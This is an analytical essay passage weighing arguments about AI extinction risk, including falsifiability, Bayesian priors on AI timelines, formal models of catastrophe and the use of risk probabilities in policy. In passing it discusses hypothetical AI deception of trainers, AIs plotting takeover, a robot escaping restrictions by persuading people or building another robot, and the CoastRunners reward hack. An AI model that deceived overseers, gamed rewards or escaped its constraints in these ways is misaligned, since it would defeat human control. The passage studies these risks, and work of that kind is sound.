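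The Bayesian version of Popper's criterion comes in degrees rather than being all or nothing. Suppose an experiment has ten possible results. A bold theory gives one of them a 91% chance and the others 1% each, while a vague theory gives each a 10% chance. If the 91% result occurs, the likelihood ratio is 9.1 in favour of the bold theory. Any other result gives a ratio of 10 in favour of the vague one. A theory that gives every result the same chance can therefore gain support only when a bolder rival's prediction fails. If the rival is just as vague, no result changes the odds between them.

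Counting every possible result as support is also a mistake. *Pop Quiz*, a short online quiz on scientific thinking, quotes an example from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, testified about the supposed danger from Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that there had been no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign" of all. But if sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, its absence had to be at least slight evidence against one.

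Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares reason in a similar way. The book's online supplement treats an AI's friendly words as weak evidence of friendly motives, because the company trained it to talk that way and many different goals could produce the same talk. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same argument could be made about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, and one could even say that most possible reasons for sharing cookies aren't generous. But they consider the poisoning theory implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

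The analogy works because we know a lot about coworkers. Suppose one in a million is a poisoner, and poisoners are ten times as likely as anyone else to bring cookies. The probability that a coworker who brings cookies is a poisoner is then only about 1 in 100,000, because the starting probability was so low. We have no comparable experience of advanced AI, and the two sides disagree about the starting probability. Someone who starts at 50% and considers friendly talk uninformative will stay at 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares also avoid Warren's mistake, since they treat friendly talk as weak evidence of safety, not as evidence of danger.

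Barnett and colleagues weaken their charge that the theory can't be tested when they write that it "would most naturally predict" that we catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which we rarely if ever do. If the theory does predict this, it can be tested, and the evidence so far counts against it. S.K. answers that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. That is reasonable, but it postpones the test. The theory's defenders could fix this by naming a level of ability at which they would expect such attempts and agreeing to lower their estimate if none appear.

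### What would change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds

Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this charge in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that wants to help and an AI with strange desires that usually coincide with helping will behave alike under ordinary conditions, so one has to look at unusual and high-pressure situations to tell them apart. They think the results so far fit their theory and count against the rival theory that nice AIs are easy to make.

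If bad behaviour under pressure supports the theory that an AI has strange desires, good behaviour under pressure must count against it. Suppose an AI with strange desires has a 90% chance of seriously misbehaving at least once in a set of hard tests, and a well-meaning but imperfect AI has a 60% chance. Misbehaviour then favours the strange-desires theory by a ratio of 1.5, while a clean result favours the well-meaning theory by a ratio of 4. These numbers are invented, but a clean result is more informative than misbehaviour whenever misbehaviour is likely on both theories.

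Yudkowsky and Soares then call language models "noisy sources of evidence" and warn against confidently assuming that lessons from them will carry over to superintelligence, since a future AI might rewrite itself or come from a completely new method. That may be right, but it weakens the bad results as evidence about superintelligence just as much as the good ones. A better reason they give for discounting friendliness in ordinary conversation is that companies train for it directly. This reason is weaker in situations that the training did not cover, which are the ones they propose to look at.

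### The replies

Defenders of the forecasts reply that "it will be safe" is no easier to check in advance than "it will kill us". They are right about superintelligence itself, but this only weakens the case for confident optimism and doesn't support confident pessimism. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to notice and fix problems as AI gradually becomes more powerful, and they point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But they are also extrapolating from weak systems to strong ones, and they also need to state what would count against their view.

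Another reply is that being untestable now doesn't make a claim false. Cosmologists expect that in about 100 billion years the expansion of the universe will have carried distant galaxies out of view. Astronomers living then could not test the theory that those galaxies exist, but it would still be true. If a claim can't be tested, neither can its denial, and they can't both be false. This reply answers anyone who concludes that a forecast is false because it is unfalsifiable. But without a test, people have to rely on their priors and on indirect arguments, which rarely justify great confidence.

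A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay argues that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical instead of empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. One such argument is that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a smarter AI might too. Such reasoning can show that a danger is possible, but it gives little evidence of how likely the danger is. The commenter also complains that when researchers demonstrate a behaviour, sceptics dismiss it as artificial. Some demonstrations deserve to be dismissed, but a sceptic who would dismiss every possible demonstration also holds a view that cannot be proved wrong.

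Defenders also say that a theory can predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. Yudkowsky compares this to expecting a chess grandmaster to beat a weaker player without knowing which moves the grandmaster will make. An engineer may likewise expect an untested aircraft to crash without knowing which part will fail first. Critics object that whenever they rule out one route to disaster, the forecasters propose another. Having many routes makes a forecast harder to refute, but evidence against individual routes can still lower the total risk. If there are five independent routes to disaster, each with a 20% chance, the total risk is 67%. Ruling out one lowers it to 59%, and ruling out three lowers it to 36%. The charge is fair when a forecaster's total never falls as routes are ruled out.

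Some worried researchers do lower their estimates. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a researcher gives a 1–5% chance, down from 5–10%, that training an AI purely to predict text would produce an agent with goals of its own. The estimate fell partly because models have remained predictors as they grew. Lowering the top of the range from 10% to 5% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2, and lowering the bottom from 5% to 1% takes a ratio of about 5. The researcher adds that most of the difficulty never seemed to lie in this danger, so the change is little evidence about the total risk.

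### Whether a formal model could settle it

When a direct experiment is too dangerous, scientists often study a simplified model. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a model would have to contain and illustrate their method with the example of a rocket. Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it points directly at the Moon, the Moon will move, and the rocket is too slow to arrive before the Moon has moved.

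They may not know enough physics to predict the flight, but an inaccurate model can still test Bob's argument if it includes the direction the rocket points, the Moon's motion and the travel time. A model with a stationary Moon would show the rocket landing, but it would be useless because it leaves out the reason Bob expects a miss. A model that meets all three requirements could still be bad, for example because it omits the Moon's diameter.

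Kovarik and colleagues apply this to the claim that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. They call it a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The argument they examine has four steps, and each adds a requirement:

| Step in the argument | What the model must include | A model that fails |
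|---|---|---|
| Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect | Things people care about, such as harm, must not be built in as ready-made labels | One that gives the AI two actions, "help" and "harm" |
| An imperfect goal gives the AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can be a resource | The AI must be able to alter or dismantle virtually everything | An online conference venue whose objects do nothing |
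| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcome must represent human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant region of space with no people |
| Restrictions will not hold a powerful enough AI | The AI must have at least one realistic way around them | A copy of the Earth inside the game Minecraft |

To illustrate the last step, they imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that the order doesn't cover, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of. A model must allow for at least one of these kinds of escape.

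Two more conditions apply whatever the argument. The designers must have at least tried to make the model resemble what they are studying. Chess, for example, is a poor model of a medieval war. For a rigorous theoretical result, a team of outstanding experts must also be able to find a strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. They could do this for some kinds of poker, but not for the real world.

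The real world satisfies every condition except the last, and simple games satisfy the last but leave out the feared dynamics. Each requirement makes a model harder to analyse, and all the environments Kovarik and colleagues use to compare the requirements are too complicated to solve. They conclude that a model meeting all of them may be too complex for rigorous analysis. The alternative is to experiment, which might mean building ever more powerful AI. Extinction from AI may therefore be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

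They do not prove that no suitable model exists, and they examine only one argument, about an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal. Still, they give a good explanation of why nobody has produced a decisive model. That explanation would hold whether or not the danger is real, so the lack of a model is a poor argument for either side.

They also hope that researchers can split the question into independent parts and study each in a simpler model. The first step already has a small-scale example in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an AI drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Examples like this can support one step but provide little evidence for the others. This approach comes close to what Barnett and colleagues want, because it would let researchers show that parts of the theory are wrong before anyone builds a superintelligence.

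### Why a fully convincing argument is hard to give

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen believes that the risk is real but doubts that current arguments on either side are very good. He contrasts them with the evidence for time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, which quickly forced physicists to agree. He describes three obstacles to making an equally strong case about AI.

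First, the most direct way to show that extinction is possible is to describe a detailed path to it, but publishing that path would create the danger. Working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would be more persuasive than speculation that an AI might find some, but nobody should publish them. This partly answers Marcus, who wants a detailed account of how everyone would die. However, anyone with a weak case could give the same excuse, so the missing details shouldn't count in the forecasters' favour. In some cases, forecasters could show the details privately to a few trusted critics.

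Second, a convincing warning may prevent the disaster. If someone had shown around 1940 that a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb. Humanity's survival would then not have been evidence against the warning. Forecasters can reduce this problem by making one forecast for the case where governments and companies carry on as they are, and another for the case where they take particular precautions. Similarly, Nielsen dislikes p(doom) because a single number hides how much the outcome depends on people's choices.

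Third, if humans can describe a path in detail, following it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, so no list of scenarios can cover everything that a superintelligence might do. I think this obstacle is smaller than it looks, because a superintelligence could also follow a path that people already understand. Finding one such path to extinction would be enough to show that extinction is possible. Nielsen also points out that some limits are predictable, since even a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics.

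Nielsen separates two questions. The first, which leaves AI out, is whether there is a simple recipe with which a bright teenager could destroy the world in a month for $10,000. The answer depends on physics and existing technology. The second is whether a superintelligence could discover such a recipe. He worries that the answer to both is yes, but separating them lets a sceptic say which one they dispute.

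### Near-certain doom and a substantial chance

The charge matters more when the forecast is more confident. Raising the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 95% requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 171. A forecaster would need 13 independent findings that each favour catastrophe by a ratio of 1.5, and tests on closely related models are not independent. If the theory makes no early predictions, the forecaster has no test results to update on and stays at 10%. A forecaster could instead start at 95%, but would then have to defend that prior with reasons that other people can check.

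Yudkowsky and Soares's book is vulnerable to this charge. A reviewer in Lawfare calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. The reviewer doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares can settle these questions. Nielsen, who grew up fearing overpopulation and nuclear war, warns that pessimists easily confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution".

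The charge does little to weaken the claim that catastrophe is a substantial risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% or 20% because the question is hard to test is already admitting uncertainty, and untestability gives no reason to lower that estimate to 0.1%. S.K. argues that even a 20% chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build a superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues don't answer that argument, because their essay is directed at people who think extinction is nearly certain.

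## The case that the claim is not extraordinary

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% still has to justify that figure. Some forecasters accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but deny that their claim starts out very improbable. If powerful AI this century was fairly likely to begin with, ordinary evidence is enough to make it a serious prospect.

Holden Karnofsky gave this view its most systematic defence in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and produced most of the research he relies on. He defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and he has in mind systems that could automate all the human work that advances science and technology. He estimated a better than 10% chance that such systems would arrive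 by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

Karnofsky at first found such forecasts too wild. He suggests that people who react this way usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes the claim look very unlikely. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, for example, we think of the huge number of startups that weren't. That gives us a low prior, and the founder has to explain why her company is different. Karnofsky looked for the comparisons that make transformative AI seem wild and asked how low a prior each one supports.

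### The most important century

Karnofsky gives a 15–30% chance that this is the "most important century", in which AI displaces humans as the main force in world events and perhaps settles the course of civilization for billions of years. That estimate looks absurdly high against a prior based on counting centuries. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and only one can be the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the prior drops below 1 in 10 million.

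The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument about people. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) examines the claim that we are, which he calls the Hinge of History Hypothesis. He measures influence by how much good people can expect to do by spending their resources now instead of investing them. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his later paper points out that a dollar growing at 5% a year becomes $17,000 in 200 years, so a donor needs a good reason to spend it today.

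*The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, a reply by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, sets out MacAskill's two arguments against the view that we live at the most influential time. The first is that we should reason as if we were a random sample of observers, which makes it very unlikely that we are the most influential. The second is inductive. Influence has tended to grow over time, so we should expect later people to have more of it than we do. MacAskill writes, in a passage quoted in *Are we living at the 'hinge of history'?* (2020), that if an argument concludes that we live at the most influential time, "we should think it more likely that our reasoning has gone wrong".

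The usual reply is that we already know we are not a typical sample. If civilization lasts a billion years, a year picked at random has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling in the first 10,000, where we are now. Early people may well have unusual influence, since they can ruin things for everyone who comes later. Someone who insists that we are typical can avoid this reply by concluding that humanity will last far less than a billion years. Philosophers call this the doomsday argument, and it gives no reason to worry less about extinction.

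Karnofsky uses our early position to raise the prior. He finds it reasonable to give a 10% chance that humanity launches a stable, galaxy-wide civilization in the next 100 centuries, or about 1 in 1,000 per century. He concedes that this is still roughly 100 times lower than his own estimate, "so there's still a burden of proof". Raising a probability of 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes a likelihood ratio of 176, and raising it to 30% takes 428.

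Karnofsky tries to narrow the gap by citing other signs that our time is unusual. For example, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep growing at its present rate for more than about another 80 centuries. He doesn't estimate how strongly these facts support his claim. If humanity were certain to launch such a civilization, and could do so only while rapid growth lasted, each of those 80 centuries would have about a 1 in 80 chance of being the one in which it happened. But that calculation assumes much of what he needs to show.

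MacAskill argues that, because our century is one of very many, we are unlikely to be among the most influential of an astronomical number of people. This is little evidence against extinction, because if AI killed everyone in 2050, there would never be an astronomical number of people. His argument makes it improbable that a vast future depends on us, which is a much stronger claim than that we might die.

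Karnofsky also objects that some people will presumably live in the most important century, and a rule like MacAskill's would lead them to conclude that they don't. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a rule that gives the wrong answer in one century and the right answer in thousands of others is still a good rule. It would be a bad rule only if no evidence could overcome it, but MacAskill's argument is about a prior, which can be revised in light of evidence.

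### How long people have been trying

Another common reason for doubt is that researchers have been trying to build human-level AI for decades without success. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson calculates how much that failure should count. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has yet built AGI, which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson then asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI arrives by 2036.

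After 65 years of research without AGI, Laplace's formula for the sunrise puts the chance of achieving it in the next year at 1 in 67, and in the next fifteen years at 18.5%. Davidson considers these estimates far too high because the formula starts with odds that are too generous for an ambitious project. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first decade.

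Davidson therefore lets the starting point vary. Call the chance of success in the first year 1/*k*, so that Laplace's formula is the case where *k* is 2. In the version Davidson mostly uses, the chance of success in the next year, after *n* failures, is 1/(*k* + *n*). To find the chance of *m* further failures in a row, multiply the chances of failing in each year. Nearly everything cancels:

$$\frac{k+n-1}{k+n}\times\frac{k+n}{k+n+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{k+n+m-2}{k+n+m-1}=\frac{k-1+n}{k-1+n+m}$$

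Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success at some point in the next *m* years:

$$P=\frac{m}{k-1+n+m}$$

The table uses 65 failed years and the 15 years to 2036. Davidson counts 64 and 16, so his own figures are slightly higher.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in the first 10 years | Chance of 65 failures in a row | Chance in the following 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 1.5% | 18.5% |
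| 1 in 50 | 17% | 43% | 11.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 60% | 8.4% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 82% | 4.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 94% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.3% | 98% | 0.5% |

The record of failure is strong evidence against Laplace's starting point of *k* = 2, since it was 54 times more probable if *k* was 300. But it was only 1.2 times more probable if *k* was 3,000 than if *k* was 300, so it is weak evidence for choosing between those two values, whose forecasts differ by a factor of eight. Decades of failed attempts therefore support the sceptic much less than they seem to. Davidson concludes that, within his framework, a forecast below about 5% for 2036 has to come mainly from having believed, before anyone started, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

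That leaves the problem of choosing *k*, and here the method is soft. Davidson used four reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. He considers this the most relevant class, and draws from it a cautious estimate of 1 in 300 and an optimistic one of 1 in 50. A list of successes is biased, which he tries to allow for in the cautious figure.
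- **Other transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020.** He assumes there were ten, and expects fewer than one to arrive every twenty years. The first-year chance should then be below about 1 in 100, or the same method would predict a flood of revolutions.
- **Past technologies that transformed work and society.** Assuming there have been two, he gets an upper limit of 1 in 130.
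- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians have resolved these at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. This class has the best data, but he considers it the least relevant.

Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak. He favours a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and would pick about 1 in 300 if he had to choose. That gives a probability of roughly 4% by 2036.

His final estimate of 8% combines the calendar-year method with two other ways of counting attempts. One counts each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as an attempt, and the other counts each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain a large share of all the attempts ever made. His central estimate was 8% using researchers' work and 15% using computing power. When he combined the three methods, he also gave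 some weight to the possibility that AGI will never be built. He set the weights by intuition, and his range for the combined estimate was 1% to 18%.

Critics object to the model as well as the inputs. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that if we start counting in ancient times, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, the simple version of the model gives the ancients the same chance of building AGI in a given year as we have. Davidson handles this by giving early years much less weight. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the Epoch piece calls the approach useless, because a "first trial" isn't a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. That goes too far, because people do have views on whether a new field will reach its main goal in ten years or a thousand, and *k* is a way of writing those views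 down.

A bigger weakness is that the method doesn't account for how close AI is to AGI. Someone who repeated the calculation at the end of 2026 with *k* at 300 would get only 2.6% for 2036, because the only new input would be five more years without AGI. Yet over those years AI systems went from doing almost no AI research to doing a substantial part of it. Leaving out this kind of evidence now makes the near-term figures too low, whereas Davidson said in 2021 that it made them too high, because the AI of the time was nowhere near AGI.

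His result is still useful as a prior. Davidson's best guesses are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. If we treat AGI and transformative AI as the same thing, reaching Karnofsky's figures from there takes modest likelihood ratios of about 1.3, 7 and 8. Even from Davidson's low-end figure of 1% by 2036, reaching 10% takes a ratio of only 11.

### Growth, hype and the lessons of history

Karnofsky also considers the objection that the world doesn't change that fast. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, whereas transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year. The economy would then double every year, rather than about every 23 years as it does at 3% growth. He finds the objection reasonable, and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that transformative AI will arrive by 2036.

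He answers that steady growth is recent. Growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and an Open Philanthropy model that projects this acceleration forward reaches explosive growth, defined as more than 30% a year, between 2043 and 2065. He admits that the model can't fully accommodate the industrial revolution, and that economists disagree about whether the data show one long acceleration or several separate periods. A more basic reason for caution is that the population model Thorstad cites extrapolated an accelerating past in the same way and failed. Long-run history therefore supports the possibility of explosive growth but is poor evidence for when it would happen.

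A more familiar objection is that AI has been overhyped before. *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* recalls that in 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. Karnofsky replies that the record is less embarrassing than people think. A review by his foundation found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people have often exaggerated how much there was even then. After 1973, few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

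There was only one real wave of overconfidence about human-level AI, half a century ago, which is a small sample. It is also stronger evidence against the forecasters' dates than against the abilities they predicted, since computers did become better than people at chess. The record is most useful as a reason to discount researchers' enthusiasm, because they have been excited both when AI was far from human level and when it was close.

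The political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object to predicting AI's future from the history of technology. Their best example is the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling and derived a "Law of Acceleration" from it. Adams later predicted that by 2025 or earlier technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Believers in accelerating progress now cite the doubling of transistors on a chip instead of coal output.

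Sceptics' extrapolations have also failed. The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks that growth naturally levels off in an S-shaped curve, and in 2005 he used one to predict that internet use would settle at around 72%. It has reached about 92% in the United States. Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute depends on beliefs about history that nobody can prove scientifically. In their view, anyone who expects AGI soon must argue that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history works in much the same way over very long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They call this a high burden, but accept that a claim of probability is easier to defend than a claim of inevitability.

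Fisher and Severini's objection weakens Karnofsky's argument from growth more than it weakens Davidson's. Davidson's calendar-year calculation doesn't assume exponential progress, or any progress at all. It does assume that AI resembles earlier research programmes closely enough to estimate *k* from them, and Fisher and Severini are right to doubt this. But if history is such an unreliable guide, it can't justify a prior of one in a million either. Their argument supports wide uncertainty, and anyone that uncertain can't rule out AGI this century.

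There is no settled field of experts on when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky writes in *AI Timelines* that his forecasts neither contradict an expert consensus nor have the support of one. He compares asking AI researchers for this forecast to asking oil or solar companies to forecast climate change, since they have some of the relevant knowledge but forecasting is a different job. He sympathises with people who find the discussion small and insular, but he wouldn't wait for a mature field to form, because that could take decades. This is a reason to act without a consensus, but not a substitute for the missing evidence.

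### From powerful AI to catastrophe

These arguments concern whether powerful AI will arrive, and none of them gives a prior for catastrophe. Even if Davidson's 8% is right, it must be multiplied by the chance that AGI, once built, causes a catastrophe by 2036, so the chance of such a catastrophe could be far lower. Karnofsky also gives at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. But that includes a world run by "digital people" (minds like ours running on computers), which not everyone would call a catastrophe.

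Using species extinction rates as the starting point gives a much lower prior. A commenter on *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a risk of roughly 1 in 100,000 per decade. The commenter's own guess for humanity's next ten years is lower, at 1 in 10 million. These figures, like the count of years that humans have survived, leave out the danger in dispute, because no other mammal has tried to build something more intelligent than itself.

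People who think AI could kill us often argue, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that it could do so out of indifference. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) illustrates the point with chimpanzees, which humans have nearly driven extinct "without even meaning to". People wanted land and other things, and chimpanzees couldn't stop them.

The comparison shows that harm doesn't require hatred, but it is a weak basis for estimating a probability. Chimpanzees still exist, and rats, pigeons and dogs have benefited from human dominance. If the reference class is all the species that live alongside us, the weaker party loses control of its future but only sometimes dies out. People also design AI systems, test them and decide which ones to keep, which chimpanzees never did with humans. How much that advantage helps depends on whether developers can tell a safe system from one that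 only looks safe.

Others argue that a loss of control follows from facts that are individually unremarkable. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* (blake8086, 2023), a short LessWrong post, lists five: AI keeps getting better, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to give AI human values, resources are finite, and people couldn't stop an AI more intelligent than they are. On this view, disaster is the ordinary expectation, and the claim that AI will be safe needs extraordinary evidence.

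The replies to the post are better than the post. One commenter observes that everyone who believes a conclusion thinks it follows naturally from the evidence, so by the post's standard nobody's own claims would ever be extraordinary. Another points out that AI can keep improving without soon surpassing humans. A third argues that a commercially useful AI has to do roughly what its users want, so developers will improve control and capability together. This commenter expects the objection that control good enough for today's systems would fail with a superintelligence, and replies that it assumes a sudden jump from one to the other. Barnett and colleagues also place their hope in gradual progress, but gradual progress helps only if mistakes show up while people can still correct them.

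In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and can't be confident that humanity would long survive it. Both premises are easy to accept. But "can't be confident" could mean a 5% chance of disaster or a 50% chance, so with a 1% chance of superintelligence, the total risk could be 0.05% or 0.5%. The argument shows that the risk isn't negligible, but not how large it is.

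Many sceptics reject the starting assumption that an AI would want anything. The mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers used to be one of them. In an unreleased conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill us, and that it was far from clear that it would have any.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he went back to the question after Jacob Tsimerman, another Fields medallist, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and asked him to advise a new institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He describes arguments on big issues as coming in layers, with the objections that occur to people immediately at the bottom, then the standard answers to them, then the answers to those answers. He had lost patience with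 climate deniers who never got past the bottom layer, and he realised that his own objections to AI risk were in that layer too.

The standard answer to the old objection that only a conscious machine could be a threat is that an AI doesn't need feelings or desires to be dangerous. A chess program has no wish to win, but it reliably chooses moves that beat us, so its opponents do well to treat it as if it wanted to win. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that an AI would pursue power outside the task it was given.

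Better-informed sceptics concentrate on that further step. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for dominance, and his *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) separates the case for AI safety from the case for AI doom. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry answers "nothing much". With Simon Friederich, he has argued that natural selection gave animals their drive to survive and dominate, whereas people select AI systems for being useful and obedient, much as they bred dogs. Believers reply that almost any long-term goal gives a system some reason to stay switched on and gather resources, whether or not anyone selected it to do so. The answer depends on what training produces, so neither side can settle the question by reflecting on what intelligence is.

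Gowers's change of heart is only slight evidence about the risk, because he is one more intelligent reader of existing arguments. He found Yudkowsky and Soares's book better than he had expected, but he claims no originality for his thoughts and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. His essay does count against the common shortcut of assuming that a claim must have a tiny prior because the first objection that comes to mind seems decisive.

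## The case against using extinction probabilities in policy

A government that acts on a 10% estimate of catastrophe has to justify its decision to the people who lose by it, whereas a person can hold the same estimate for reasons that nobody else finds convincing. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no government can provide that justification with the forecasts it has. They don't mind such forecasts as an academic exercise and think companies may find them helpful, but they object to using them to make public policy.

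Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing their evidence. They think people forget to ask for evidence in the case of AI because most of the probabilities we see come from some grounded method, so a number seems more reliable than a worry expressed in words.

### What could support a number

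Forecasters usually base a probability on a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen, but it is still accurate enough to set a premium. Reference classes are harder to find for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, points out that no country had left the eurozone when people were forecasting a Greek exit in 2015. But forecasters could still class a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

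Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for politics but think extinction from AI is much less like any past event. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. In their view, none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That is too strong a claim about building one, since Davidson used a list of ambitious research programmes to make a weak but usable estimate of when AGI might arrive. It is much more plausible for loss of control, where comparisons with chimpanzees and dogs produced no estimate.

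A tested theory can let scientists estimate the risk of an event no one has seen, such as an asteroid causing a global catastrophe. They have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how frequency falls as energy rises, and they can extend that relationship to impacts too large and rare to have been observed. They can then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. The extrapolation works because the same physical process produces small and large impacts. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers estimate the computing power AGI needs from the number of computations in a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this far shakier, and those assumptions have no bearing on whether AGI could be controlled. Carlsmith's six-step argument is structured as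 a deduction, but each of its inputs is a judgement.

A reader commenting on the essay noticed another difference. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human activity, but without human activity there is no AI risk. Climate scientists can at least compare a policy with business as usual. For AI, it is unclear what a world without precautions would look like, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a good product. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here. But Nielsen's suggestion of separate forecasts for separate courses of action would solve much of the problem, and legislators need those forecasts anyway, because how much a particular law would change the chance of doom matters more to a vote than the overall chance.

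A forecast based on neither past cases nor a theory is a personal judgement, and such judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) put it at 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction probabilities should not be used in policy because a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would make people who benefit from those models give them up because of a speculative future danger. The principle is a good objection to a law justified only by a probability, but it doesn't favour inaction as clearly as they suppose. Someone who fears being killed by an AI can also reasonably reject the developer's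 belief that it is safe, and states regularly stop some people from imposing risks on others.

### Telling a good forecaster from an alarmist

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record may not be enough reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain a probability, because skill on some questions may not carry over to others. We wouldn't believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year, even if they had called many elections correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a statistical argument, the most original part of their essay.

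The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and scores closer to zero are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. If it doesn't happen, they score about −0.01 and almost exactly 0. If it does, they score −4.6 and −13.8. Compared with the first, the second forecaster gains about 0.01 points each time such an event doesn't happen and loses 9.2 points when one does, so it takes more than 900 forecasts of events that don't happen to make up for one that does.

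Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two ideal forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G knows it too but never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, or about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

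The conclusion depends on a detail of the set-up, which is that F and G answer different questions. To see why this matters, write ε for G's floor of 0.01. On a question whose true probability *p* is below ε, F's expected lead is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\approx p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+\varepsilon-p$$

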